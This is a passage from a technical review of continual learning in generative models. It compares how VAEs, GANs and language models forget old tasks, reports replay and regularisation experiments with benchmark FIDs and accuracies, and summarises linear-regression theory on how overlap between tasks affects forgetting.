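### Faces

The experiments on CelebA give better evidence of reuse because they include a separate VAE for each task and a jointly trained VAE, which had an FID of 88.

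| Method | CI, 5 tasks | Dirichlet, α = 1, 10 tasks | Dirichlet, α = 100, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 103 | 105 | 109 |
| Generative replay | 105 | 109 | 102 |
| Multiband VAE | 95 | 93 | 89 |

Multiband VAE closed 8 of the 15 points between separate and joint training on the class-incremental split, 12 of 17 on the Dirichlet split with α = 1, and 20 of 21 with α = 100. It closed a larger share of the gap when the tasks had more in common. The class-incremental tasks differed in hair colour and headwear, but they still had faces in common.

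Most of the gain at α = 1 was in variety, measured by recall. Multiband VAE's recall was 22%, compared with 7.6% for the separate models, 7.4% for plain replay and 30% for the joint model. Its precision was 33%, close to the joint model's 35%.

Deja and colleagues also tracked each task's FID through the α = 1 sequence. Most new tasks started with a better score than the one before, which they interpret as forward transfer. The scores of some earlier tasks improved after later training, which is backward transfer.

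### Detector data from CERN

The most practical test used the CERN data, which simulate readings from the Zero Degree Calorimeter, a detector in the ALICE experiment. The detector has a grid of 44 × 44 fibres that records the energy a particle deposits, and particles with higher energies produce larger patterns on the grid. Splitting the data by particle energy imitates a collider whose settings change between periods of data collection.

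Physicists care more about the total energy in certain groups of fibres than about how the image looks, so the score is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions of these totals. Multiband VAE scored 6.6, compared with 11.1 for plain replay and 7.7 for Lifelong-VAE, the best earlier method. The convolutional version did worse, at 8.1.

Under plain replay, scores on old tasks got worse as training continued. With Multiband VAE, new tasks started from better scores, and some old ones improved after training on later energies. This improvement is direct evidence of backward transfer. The better starting scores are weaker evidence of forward transfer, because some energy ranges may be easier to simulate. Training a separate model on each range would have settled this, as it did for CelebA.

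### The version for GANs

In *Adapt & Align*, Deja and colleagues extended the method to GANs. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so it provides no code for a real image. The GAN version instead trains a local GAN on the new task, starting from the weights of the previous local one, and generates images from random codes. These codes and images then serve as the training pairs for the new task, in the same way as the replayed pairs for the old ones:

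Σ ‖x̃ᵢ − G(T(ξ, i))‖²

Here G is the global generator, and the sum runs over all tasks, including the current one. As before, the translator trains first, and then both networks train together. After task 1, the global generator therefore trains only on generated images, so even the newest task's data has already been copied once.

The GANs' sharper images usually outweighed this drawback. On the Dirichlet splits, the GAN version scored 20 on MNIST and 58 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 30 and 77 for the convolutional VAE. On Omniglot with 20 tasks, it scored 3 on the class-incremental split and 4 on the Dirichlet split. On the CERN data, however, it scored 10.3, worse than the VAE's 6.6 and only slightly better than plain replay.

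On CelebA, the GAN reached FIDs of 39 on the class-incremental split, 60 at α = 1 and 37 at α = 100. All three are far better than any VAE result, but a GAN trained jointly on the same data scored 19. Even at α = 100, where every task resembled a random sample of the dataset, the GAN's FID was nearly twice that of joint training. The VAE nearly matched joint training at α = 100, with an FID of 89 against 88, but partly because the jointly trained VAE produces blurry faces and is easy to match.

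Unlike the VAE, the GAN did much worse at α = 1 than on the class-incremental split, with both precision and recall falling from about 80% to 67%. The α = 1 split had ten tasks instead of five, so the extra rounds of copying may have caused the drop.

The GAN still had difficulty with long sequences of varied photographs. On five class-incremental tasks from CIFAR-10, it scored 73, compared with 43 for joint training. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, it scored 144 with 52% recall, compared with 40 and 84% for joint training.

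Deja and colleagues also trained a classifier on the generated images, using their positions in the shared space. Its accuracy on real MNIST images was 98.5% after five class-incremental tasks and 96.7% after ten Dirichlet tasks. On Fashion-MNIST it was 83.8% and 82.2%. The generated images kept nearly as much information about the classes under the Dirichlet split, where classes recur, as under the class-incremental split. The different numbers of tasks again make this comparison less certain.

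### Adding components when data do not fit

A model can also combine new data with old by growing. It uses an existing part for new data that resemble something it already covers, and adds a part for data that don't. This can work without a task index or any signal that a new task has begun.

Continual unsupervised representation learning (CURL) aligns new data with old. As Deja and colleagues describe it, CURL infers which component an image belongs to and stores the images it models poorly in a buffer. When the buffer is full, CURL adds a component for them. A new image of a familiar digit should fit an existing component, so it should not lead CURL to add one. CURL also replays generated samples so that training does not erase the older components.

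CURL is the only one of the expanding models discussed here with scores on Dirichlet splits. On Omniglot and Fashion-MNIST, it did slightly better on Dirichlet splits than on class-incremental ones, but on MNIST it did much worse. Inferring the component from the image therefore seems to help with recurring classes on some datasets but not all.

#### ORVAE

Many expanding models avoid forgetting by freezing old components, which then do not help the model learn new data. Ye and Bors (2023) addressed this with ORVAE in *Learning Dynamic Latent Spaces for Lifelong Generative Modelling*. ORVAE keeps a memory of up to 512 images and compares its loss on them with its loss on each new batch. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it freezes the current component and adds another.

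The new component K reuses the frozen ones through a weighted mixture of codes:

Q_K = Σ π_i Q_i + π_K Q′_K

Here Q_i is the distribution of codes from frozen component i, Q′_K is the distribution from the new component, and the weights π sum to one. The decoder combines intermediate results from the components in a similar way. Training adjusts the weights along with the new component, so the new component can rely more on old components that help and less on those that interfere. This allows forward transfer to the new component but no backward transfer to the frozen ones.

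Ye and Bors tested ORVAE on class-incremental streams and on one stream that mixed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot at random. The mixed stream follows the same distribution throughout, so old and new data overlap completely. On it, ORVAE reached a log-likelihood of −227.6 with 13 components, slightly better than the −230.0 that CN-DPM, the Dirichlet process mixture model, reached with 30. But a stream whose distribution never changes shouldn't require 13 components, so the signal for growth apparently responds to more than new kinds of data. The tests also provide little evidence about forgetting in generated images, because likelihood can fail to reflect it and the FIDs for CIFAR-10 (122.7 for ORVAE and 142.4 for CN-DPM) measure how well the models reconstruct input images.

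#### A growing teacher and a single student

In *Task-Free Continual Generative Modelling Via Dynamic Teacher-Student Framework*, Ye and Bors (2025) use a growing set of generators (the teacher) to train a single VAE of fixed size (the student). Each generator in the teacher, called an expert, can be a VAE, a GAN or a diffusion model.

A memory holds up to 5,000 recent images, on which the newest expert trains. When the memory is full, the method generates images from every frozen expert and measures their FID from the images in memory. It adds an expert if

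min FID(samples from expert j, memory) ≥ ν

that is, if the memory is far from all the frozen experts. The current expert is then frozen, the memory is emptied and a new expert starts. If the images resemble those of a frozen expert, the current one simply continues training.

The student trains on the images in memory and on samples from all the frozen experts. This is generative replay, but each expert learns only from real images and never changes afterwards, so errors don't build up through repeated copying. To limit the number of experts, the method can remove redundant ones. It uses the student's encoder to find the two experts whose samples have the most similar codes, and deletes the one that differs less from the rest.

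The main test joined six datasets, including MNIST, MNIST rotated by 180 degrees, Fashion-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with inverted colours. The table gives the student's average FID and the final number of experts.

| Method | Average FID | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 194.0 | 1 |
| Replay from a random memory | 154.2 | 1 |
| CN-DPM | 104.8 | 18 |
| VAE experts | 102.6 | 11 |
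| GAN experts | 49.0 | 16 |
| GAN experts, with removal | 43.1 | 7 |

Diffusion experts did best, at 42.0, but took much longer to train. The student was a VAE in every version of the method, so the gap between VAE and GAN experts comes from the quality of the samples the student learned from.

Removing nine of the 16 GAN experts improved the score, which suggests that many were redundant. But when Ye and Bors also split each dataset into five tasks of two classes, removal worsened the average FID from 47.2 to 52.1. The remaining experts have to cover more kinds of image, and a fixed limit does not vary with the number of kinds.

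The rotated and inverted datasets make some tasks similar, but a Dirichlet split is a different test because it mixes new images of an old class with other classes. The results also don't show whether similarity helped. With GAN experts, MNIST and its rotated copy both ended with FIDs of about 11, but there was no run without the copy for comparison. New images of an old kind can improve the student but not the frozen expert from which it keeps learning.

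#### A growing memory

In DEMD, another 2025 system, the memory grows. Ye and Bors's *Online Task-Free Continual Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution* divides a store of at most 2,000 real images into small buffers, each intended for one kind of image. A network turns each new image into a feature vector. If the vector's cosine distance from every buffer's average exceeds a threshold, the image starts a new buffer. Otherwise, the image goes to the nearest buffer that covers its kind, or to a general store of recent images if that buffer is full.

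Multiband VAE uses the same comparison to decide when a new image can replace an old one. In DEMD, a close match means the image needs no new buffer. On split MNIST, it opened roughly one buffer per digit without using any labels. When the store is full, DEMD deletes one of the two most similar buffers.

DEMD had an FID of 23.6 on split MNIST and 73.3 on split CIFAR-10. The best earlier memory-based system scored 28.6 and 76.6, and a growing set of GANs scored 54.3 and 115.4. Ye and Bors attribute the GANs' poor results partly to weaker generators and partly to freezing the generators, which prevents them from learning from later images.

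None of the tests used a Dirichlet split. One made the classes uneven by keeping only 200 images of every second class, but no class reappeared in a later task. The closest to an overlapping test used two celebrity photo collections in sequence, CelebA and CACD, on which DEMD scored 45.3 and the best earlier system scored 48.4. Real images of a returning class could improve DEMD's generator directly, but if the buffer for that class were full, it would not store them, and they would soon be lost from the memory.

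### A VAE without replay

Enescu and Sahbi (2025), in *Frugal Incremental Generative Modeling using Variational Autoencoders*, avoid replay by restricting how the decoder's weights can change. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W. If a change ΔW satisfies ΔW h = 0 for every input from the earlier tasks, the layer's output for those tasks stays exactly the same. The method therefore looks for directions in which the old inputs hardly vary. These are the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. With those eigenvectors as the columns of U, it replaces each gradient g by

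ḡ = U Uᵀ g

which removes the part that would disturb old outputs. Like EWC, this protects earlier tasks without their data. But it takes account of how the inputs vary together, which the diagonal penalty of EWC ignores.

Each class also has its own Gaussian in the latent space. Before training on a new task, the method pushes the centres of the new Gaussians away from one another and from the old centres, which stay fixed. This keeps the decoder's inputs for different classes distinct, so that new classes leave more directions free for later ones.

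The free directions can still run out. One version of the model stays almost the same size, adding only a few thousand stored numbers per class. Another adds a new final layer for each task and reuses the rest of the decoder. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs divided into ten tasks, the two versions reached accuracies of 83.7% and 84.4%. The results are not given as FIDs because the VAE generates feature vectors from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, instead of images. Enescu and Sahbi used the generated features to adapt a classifier and then tested it on real photographs.

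Storing all the real features gave 83.5% accuracy on the birds and took 4.6 million numbers, compared with about 3 million for the smaller VAE. On CIFAR-100, the VAE saved much more storage (2.6 million numbers instead of 38.4 million), but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.7%. The results also depend on more than the projection. On the birds, accuracy was only 69.3% until the researchers normalised each class's features before training and reversed this after generation, which requires storing statistics for every class.

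Enescu and Sahbi assume that no class appears in more than one task, so their experiments do not test reuse across overlapping tasks. If a class did return, its old Gaussian would stay where it was and the projection would block most changes to what the decoder generates from it, so the new examples could do little to improve those samples.

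## How overlap between tasks affects forgetting in theory

The experiments on Dirichlet splits don't settle whether partly overlapping tasks cause more or less forgetting than separate ones. Theorists have mostly studied this question in linear regression, where they can calculate forgetting exactly, and have checked their predictions on classifiers. Nearly all the results below therefore concern regression and classification, and apply to generators only under further conditions.

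### Two tasks and two weights

A linear model multiplies an input x by weights w to predict a number, w · x. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, train such a model on one task after another. Many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly, and at least one setting fits all the tasks. Gradient descent starts from the weights learned on the previous task and ends at the nearest setting that fits the new task.

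Suppose a model has two weights, whose correct values are (1, 1), and training starts from (0, 0). Task 1 has a single input, (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1. Training on it gives the weights (1, 0). The second weight stays at zero because this input gives no information about it.

Task 2 also has a single input of length 1, at an angle θ to the first: (cos θ, sin θ). Its correct answer is cos θ + sin θ, but the model predicts only cos θ, so it falls short by sin θ. Gradient descent corrects this by adding sin θ times the new input to the weights, which become

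(1 + sin θ cos θ, sin² θ)

The model's output for task 1 is the first weight, which is now wrong by sin θ cos θ. Task 2 requires a correction of size sin θ, and a fraction cos θ of that correction also changes the output for task 1.

| Angle between inputs | Correction needed | Share that affects task 1 | Squared error on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
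| 75° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0° there is nothing new to learn, and at 90° the new learning doesn't touch the old. Forgetting is worst in between.

Tasks with many inputs have several such angles between them, called principal angles. Evron and colleagues prove that the model forgets nothing, whatever the correct answers are, if and only if every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

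Suppose each class had its own input direction, at right angles to all the others. However many classes two tasks shared, every angle would be 0° or 90°, so there would be no forgetting. In this model, forgetting comes from inputs that are similar but not the same, such as threes and eights, rather than from classes that recur.

Repeating the tasks changes which angle θ between them leaves the largest error. If the two tasks alternate for n rounds, the squared error on task 1 is (cos² θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin² θ. After ten rounds, this error is largest at about 13°, where it is 0.02, compared with about a millionth at 45°. Similar tasks cause less forgetting at first, but the model recovers from it more slowly. When a fixed set of tasks keeps returning in random order, the expected forgetting shrinks towards zero, whatever the tasks are.

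### Better performance without less forgetting

In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) instead define two tasks as similar if their correct weights are close together. The inputs are random. The error on a task is the squared distance between the model's weights and the task's correct weights, which equals the expected squared error on new, noise-free examples.

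With n examples per task and p weights, let r = 1 − n/p. If the answers contain no noise, the expected forgetting after two tasks is

−r(1 − r)‖w₁‖² + (1 − r)‖w₁ − w₂‖²

where w₁ and w₂ are the two tasks' correct weights. Suppose that there are twice as many weights as examples and that w₁ and w₂ have length 1. If the tasks are identical, forgetting is −0.25, which means that task 2 improved task 1, and the final error averaged over both tasks is 0.25. If w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, forgetting is 0.75 and the average error is 1.

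The average final error always falls as tasks become more similar, however many tasks there are, but forgetting can rise. Forgetting is the final error on a task minus the error just after training on it. Lin and colleagues consider four tasks, of which the first two are unrelated to the last two. Let D be the squared distance between the correct weights of tasks 1 and 2. With twice as many weights as examples, this distance adds 0.19D to the final errors on these two tasks. It adds 0.25D to the error on task 2 just after training, because task 1 was a worse preparation for it. Forgetting therefore falls as tasks 1 and 2 become less similar, although the final model is worse.

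As with the rigid model earlier, less forgetting here reflects poorer learning. The effect also requires fewer than about 2.6 weights per example. Lin and colleagues don't state this condition, but it follows from the formula. With more weights, greater similarity reduces forgetting in this case too.

They found both patterns in a network trained to decide whether an MNIST digit belonged to a given set. With two tasks, forgetting fell as the sets shared more digits, but with four tasks, it rose when the first two sets shared more. In the two-task test, however, sets with no digits in common required opposite answers for every digit, such as "yes" for a zero in task 1 and "no" for the same zero in task 2. The test therefore measured forgetting between contradictory tasks as much as between separate ones.

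Two definitions of forgetting can give opposite results for the same model. In the example with two weights at 45°, the weights move from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). Evron and colleagues measure the squared error on the old training inputs, which rises from 0 to 0.25, so by their measure the model has forgotten some of task 1. It could not have improved by this measure, because it had already fitted those inputs perfectly. Lin and colleagues measure the squared distance from the correct weights, (1, 1), which halves, so by their measure the model got better at task 1.

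### Forgetting that peaks at intermediate similarity

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, create the second task by rotating the inputs of the first at random while keeping the answers. They measure dissimilarity by the share a of all dimensions that the rotation affects. In a heavily overparameterised model, one with far more weights than the data can determine, the worst-case expected forgetting is

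a²(1 − a)²

which peaks when the rotation affects half the dimensions. When the inputs span every dimension, it is 2a, so forgetting keeps rising as the tasks become less similar. Their general formula for large models gives the values in between.

| Dimensions the inputs span | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| 2% | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.021 |

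The difference comes from the angle between an input and its rotated version. In a space with very many dimensions, a fully random rotation turns an input by almost 90°, so the tasks hardly interfere, while a partial rotation leaves it at an intermediate angle. If the inputs span every dimension, each task determines all the weights, and the second task's solution replaces the first's. The peak also requires a lot of spare capacity. Even when the inputs span only 10% of the dimensions, forgetting is highest for the least similar tasks.

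Goldfarb and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, whose images are 28 pixels wide, by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each image. In a network with layers 400 units wide, forgetting peaked when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide. With layers 20 units wide, the peak was less pronounced, and partial shuffling caused about as much forgetting as complete shuffling.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the intermediate peak arises from tasks that share features but need opposite weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the two-weight example a single solution fits both tasks, yet forgetting still peaks at 45°.

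### Bounds that rise with every difference

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, reach the simpler conclusion that less similar tasks cause more forgetting. They study models that see each example only once. Like Lin and colleagues, they measure similarity by the distance between the tasks' best weights. Their theory covers convex losses, for which training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. It gives upper bounds on forgetting that never decrease as the distance between tasks grows.

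An upper bound on forgetting can rise while forgetting falls, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds can't capture a peak at intermediate similarity. Evron and colleagues traced an earlier disagreement of this kind to a loose upper bound. The theory in *Formalizing Forgetting* is therefore compatible with a peak, and the evidence against one has to come from the experiments.

In these experiments, a network learned six classification tasks, and the sixth shared some content with the first. The table shows the average backward transfer to the first five tasks in percentage points of accuracy, so negative numbers mean forgetting. For CIFAR-100, the difference from task 1 is the share of the last task's classes that are new. For MNIST, it is the share of pixel positions reshuffled.

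| Difference from task 1 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −22.4 | +0.6 |
| 40% | −23.7 | −4.5 |
| 100% | −26.5 | −5.5 |

Forgetting rises as the tasks differ more, but this test favours overlap because the last task retrains the network on the content of task 1 just before the final measurement, and each class keeps the same label throughout. The overlap also directly involves only one of the five tasks in the average.

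In the MNIST results, which are the closest to Goldfarb and colleagues' experiment, most of the increase had already occurred by 40%. The table has no measurements between 40% and 100%, so it could miss a peak there. Cao and colleagues also made only one pass over 2,500 examples per task, while Goldfarb and colleagues made 100 passes over each task. The theory behind the peak assumes that training continues until the model fits each task perfectly.

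The two sides also disagree about the best order for overlapping tasks. Lin and colleagues prove that alternating between two kinds of task minimises forgetting in sequences of four or six tasks. Cao and colleagues found it better to place the two similar tasks in a sequence next to each other. Under their theoretical limits, either order can be better, depending on a factor that they note partly reflects how they derived the limits.

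### Mixing old data in or revisiting it afterwards

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, add replay of stored examples to Lin and colleagues' linear model. They compare the usual method, which mixes old examples with the new data, with training on the new task first and then on the stored examples of each old task in turn. With little noise, mixing works better for similar tasks, and revisiting works better for dissimilar ones. For two tasks, they prove that revisiting leads to less forgetting exactly when

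(ξ₁‖w₁ − w₂‖² + ξ₂σ²) / ‖w₁‖² > 1

where σ² is the noise in the answers, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are positive constants that depend on the numbers of weights and examples.

Two conflicting examples show why. Suppose the old input (1, 0) has the answer 1, and a new input only 15° away has the answer −1. To fit both, the model needs the weights (1, −7.6), because only a very large second weight can separate such similar inputs. That weight would spoil its predictions for other inputs. Training on the old example, then the new one, then the old one again ends at about (1, −0.5). The model then no longer fits the new example, predicting 0.83 instead of −1.

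Deng and colleagues then tested a hybrid method on image classifiers that are told which task each image belongs to. The method mixes data from the old tasks into training on the new one, except for the least similar old task, which it revisits afterwards. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.9% with five tasks and from 68.0% to 72.3% with 20. On another set of photographs, they made tasks less similar by mislabelling some of the training images in the first two tasks. The hybrid's advantage grew from 2.7 percentage points with 5% wrong labels to 4.7 points with 20%.

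### Forgetting with all the old data

Even replaying every old example doesn't guarantee that a classifier remembers a task. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analyse a small two-layer network that trains on all the data so far. Each example contains random noise and a feature that indicates its class. The network can fit its training examples by learning the feature or by memorising the noise, but only the feature helps it classify new examples.

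Whether it remembers task k depends largely on the accumulated signal

Σ s_p³ A(p, k)

where s_p is the strength of the feature in task p, and A(p, k) is how closely that feature aligns with the one in task k. A feature that is twice as strong counts eight times as much. If the sum is too small compared with the noise, the network can lose task k while still training on its data. Tasks with related features add to the sum, so overlap protects old tasks and can even rescue one that the network learned badly at first.

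In one simulation, a network was trained on three tasks with weak features. When the tasks were almost uncorrelated (0.01), the network forgot the first task despite full replay. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.7, the later tasks reinforced the first.

The definition of the noise is wrong because it implies a negative variance in some directions whenever the features are correlated. Keeping the noise at right angles to every feature, as the researchers evidently intended, would probably fix this.

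### When replay increases forgetting

Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that replaying a few real examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none. Their proof covers linear regression without noise, in which one solution fits every task.

An example with three weights shows how. Let the correct weights be (0, 1, −1) and let training start from zero. The first ten tasks contain the input (1, 0, 0), and one of them also contains (1, 1, 1). The correct answer for both inputs is 0, which the starting weights already give, so the weights stay at zero. The eleventh task contains (0, 0, 1), for which the correct answer is −1.

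Training on the eleventh task alone gives the weights (0, 0, −1). The model is then wrong by 1 on (1, 1, 1) but still right on (1, 0, 0). If we also replay (1, 1, 1) during this training, the weights end at (½, ½, −1). These weights fit the eleventh task and the replayed input, but they are wrong by ½ on (1, 0, 0), which appears in all ten old tasks. Replay therefore raises the squared error averaged over the old tasks from 0.1 to 0.25.

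That example is a deliberately bad choice, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. The tasks in each pair are at a very small angle to each other, so there is little forgetting without replay, and replaying a few examples moves the effective angle closer to 45°. If every angle between the two tasks' sets of solutions is at least 45°, random replay does not increase forgetting on average. With enough examples, replay eliminates forgetting at any angle.

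In this model, replay is therefore riskiest for very similar tasks. Deng and colleagues recommend mixing old and new data for such tasks, but the two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues compare two ways of replaying and measure similarity by the distance between the correct weights.

### What would have to hold for generators

Completely separate tasks are the safest case in linear regression, where tasks at right angles never interfere, but the worst case for a generator without a task index. The generator's total probability is fixed, so giving more to a new task leaves less for the old one, as in the two-cluster model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that replay can prevent this loss of the old component only if old samples enter the training data.

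The linear results could carry over if a single set of weights can serve every task without this competition, which a task index makes possible. A diffusion model with a task index comes closest to the theory because it also trains on a squared error. For the results to apply, its weights would have to move so little that the network behaved almost like a linear model. The gradients of individual examples would then take the place of the inputs, and the angles between these gradients would determine how much the model forgets.

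There is some reason to doubt this. At high noise, a diffusion model's gradients for different images point in nearly the same direction, and the linear model predicts little forgetting when the angles between gradients are that small. Yet Zając and colleagues found that the loss on old images rose mainly at high noise. The two findings come from different diffusion models, but small differences between gradients may cause more forgetting than the linear model predicts.

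The Dirichlet results fit the prediction that similar tasks lead to better final performance. With ten tasks from CelebA, generative replay and Multiband VAE both had better final FIDs at α = 100 than at α = 1. The proof that replay can increase forgetting doesn't explain why generative replay failed on the Dirichlet split of MNIST, because the proof is about replaying a few real examples, while generative replay uses a large number of flawed generated ones.

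Whether forgetting in generators peaks at intermediate overlap remains open. On Omniglot, five of the eight earlier methods did worse on the Dirichlet split than with separate classes, which is consistent with a peak. But most of those methods were designed to prevent forgetting, while the theory describes plain sequential training. The scores are also final FIDs, not measures of forgetting. A direct test would train one generator sequentially on the same number of tasks at several values of α, and record its score just after each task and at the end.

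## Regularisation and replay in language and text-to-image models

Most of the generators discussed so far started from random weights and learned a few tasks of similar size. Large language and text-to-image models are instead pretrained on a vast mixed corpus, then trained further on much smaller datasets, such as legal documents or ten photographs of one dog.

In continual learning terms, pretraining is the first task. Its data are often secret or too large to keep, so replaying them may be impossible. Later tasks nearly always overlap with it, because a corpus collected from the web already contains some legal text, some Spanish and many pictures of dogs.

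The prompt plays much of the role of the task index. If a user asks for a dog, the model doesn't have to divide its probability between dogs and cats. But "dog" can mean the dogs from pretraining as well as the one in the new photographs, so the prompt separates old data from new less cleanly than a task index does.

### Replay without stored text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training raises the probability it gives to each next token in the data. Since the model can sample from what it has learned, it can write its own replay examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested how well this works, using the loss

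L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_new is the usual next-token loss on the new data. They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's predictions and the new model's at each position in that text. They call this regularisation, but it restricts the model's predictions on replayed examples, not its weights.

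If the old model wrote the replayed text x, the two versions have the same optimum, because

KL(p_old ‖ p_new) = E[log p_old(x)] − E[log p_new(x)]

The first term on the right is constant and the second, with its minus sign, is the next-token loss. The KL loss is less noisy. If the old model gives "blue" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, the KL loss uses both percentages, whereas a sampled sentence contains only one of the two words.

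In the smallest test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of a sum. Accuracy on the old tasks collapsed with plain training, but generative replay eliminated forgetting, even though the model had regenerated the first task's examples three times by the end. Such tasks suit generative replay because strings of digits can't blur the way images can.

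In a more realistic test, a model with 205 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematics, with λ = 10. Plain training learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the web text. LoRA, which trains only a few added parameters, learned less and forgot more. KL replay forgot least, and it worked as well with text generated by the model as with real pretraining text. The next-token version performed only slightly worse.

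In these tests, each generated text starts with a marker that identifies its corpus. Marek and colleagues explain that without a marker, the model would have no indication of which corpus to start writing from, so its loss on the old text would rise even if it had forgotten nothing else. The mixing weight w in the two-cluster model measures this kind of loss. Because the marker acts as a task index, the results measure how well the model continues web text, but not how often it would produce such text unprompted.

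The largest experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose pretraining data are not public. When the researchers gave it only the start-of-text marker, it generated passages that resembled pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an account of Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge.

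KL replay almost eliminated the forgetting, whether it used the model's own text or the public corpus of another model, OLMo 3. Replaying the public corpus with a next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss makes the model learn an unfamiliar corpus, while the KL loss only preserves its predictions on that corpus. This matches Masip and colleagues' finding with diffusion models that the target matters more than the replayed input.

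### Capacity and learning rate

Replay can prevent forgetting only if some setting of the weights suits both the old data and the new. Earlier work estimated that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 6-million-parameter model can store at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish with KL replay.

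The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had no spare capacity, so it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and λ only changed the balance between the two. Van de Ven and colleagues had found limited capacity a poor explanation for forgetting because a model trained on both tasks together could learn them. But here, a model of the same size could not reach a low loss on both languages even when trained on them together. This matters in practice because developers often train small models for very long, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, to keep running costs low.

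Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay made a bigger difference than size.

Forgetting also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A high rate in pretraining and a low rate afterwards each reduced forgetting. Below a certain point, lowering the later rate did not reduce forgetting any further, and halving it doubled the number of steps. With replay, the model could train at a high rate with little forgetting, so it reached the same loss on the new data in less time.

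Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. None included EWC, so they do not compare replay with a penalty on the weights.

### Remembering individual facts

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for facts such as a person's employer. It analyses a one-layer transformer, a much simplified language model. Each token in a question, such as a first name, has weights that record how strongly it points to each possible answer. Training moves these weights towards values that depend on how often the token and the answer occur together in the current data.

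If all the data are new, the old associations eventually disappear, wherever the weights started. If a share α of the data is new and the rest is replayed, the answers associated with a token instead approach the mixture

(1 − α) · old answers + α · new answers

so the old answers keep a place. Wang and colleagues conclude that replay changes where training ends, whereas a penalty such as EWC changes only how fast it gets there.

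That conclusion about EWC is too strong as a general rule. Their equation has a term that pulls the end point towards the old weights. They set this term aside because it preserves what the model learned about a token only if every weight for that token is important, which they consider unrealistic. But in the two-cluster model, EWC changes the end point by keeping w from falling to zero.

To check the analysis on full language models, Wang and colleagues invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. Two models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, first learned the biographies of 100,000 people and then those of the other 20,000. The table shows how often Qwen correctly predicted the first token of an answer after the second stage. Before that stage, it did so for about 95% of the old facts. In the replay rows, a tenth of the training text was replayed.

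| Second stage | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 25.2% | 95.4% |
| EWC, weakest penalty | 23.2% | 95.2% |
| EWC, strongest penalty | 13.2% | 95.2% |
| Generated replay (LAMOL) | 62.6% | 95.4% |
| Generated replay (STOC) | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| Real replay, half of the old people | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Real replay, all of the old people | 94.2% | 95.5% |

EWC didn't help at any of the three strengths tested. It also made the new answers less accurate after their first token, and the share that were completely correct fell from 65% to between 10% and 40%. EWC slowed forgetting early in training, but each run continued until the model had learned most of the new facts, so a penalty that slows learning and forgetting alike brings no benefit.

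Replay also seems to have protected facts that it never repeated. If scores stayed near 95% for the half of the earlier people whose biographies were replayed, scores for the other half must have been about 70%, far above the 25% without replay. Much of what training without replay appeared to erase was therefore probably still in the weights.

The two kinds of generated replay differ in their prompts. LAMOL, an earlier method, starts each text with a special token. STOC, which Wang and colleagues introduced, uses the snippets of new text that receive the most attention from the model, on the theory that these carry the most specific information. Both did much worse than real replay, whereas Marek and colleagues found no difference between replaying real and generated text.

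The difference may come from what the two studies measured. A representative sample of text can preserve a model's average performance on a corpus but easily miss a fact about one person. Generated biographies can leave people out or get their details wrong, and LAMOL's were highly repetitive. Generated replay also depends on how well the model recalls the facts. With Pythia, the smaller model, accuracy on the old facts rose only from 9% without replay to 13% with LAMOL and 22% with STOC.

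In a test with real text, Wang and colleagues trained two larger models on a billion tokens from a legal corpus. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. After plain training, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 22% on subjects other than law and 24% on law. With STOC it scored 40% and 31%, so replay improved performance in law as well as in the other subjects.

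### Storing image codes

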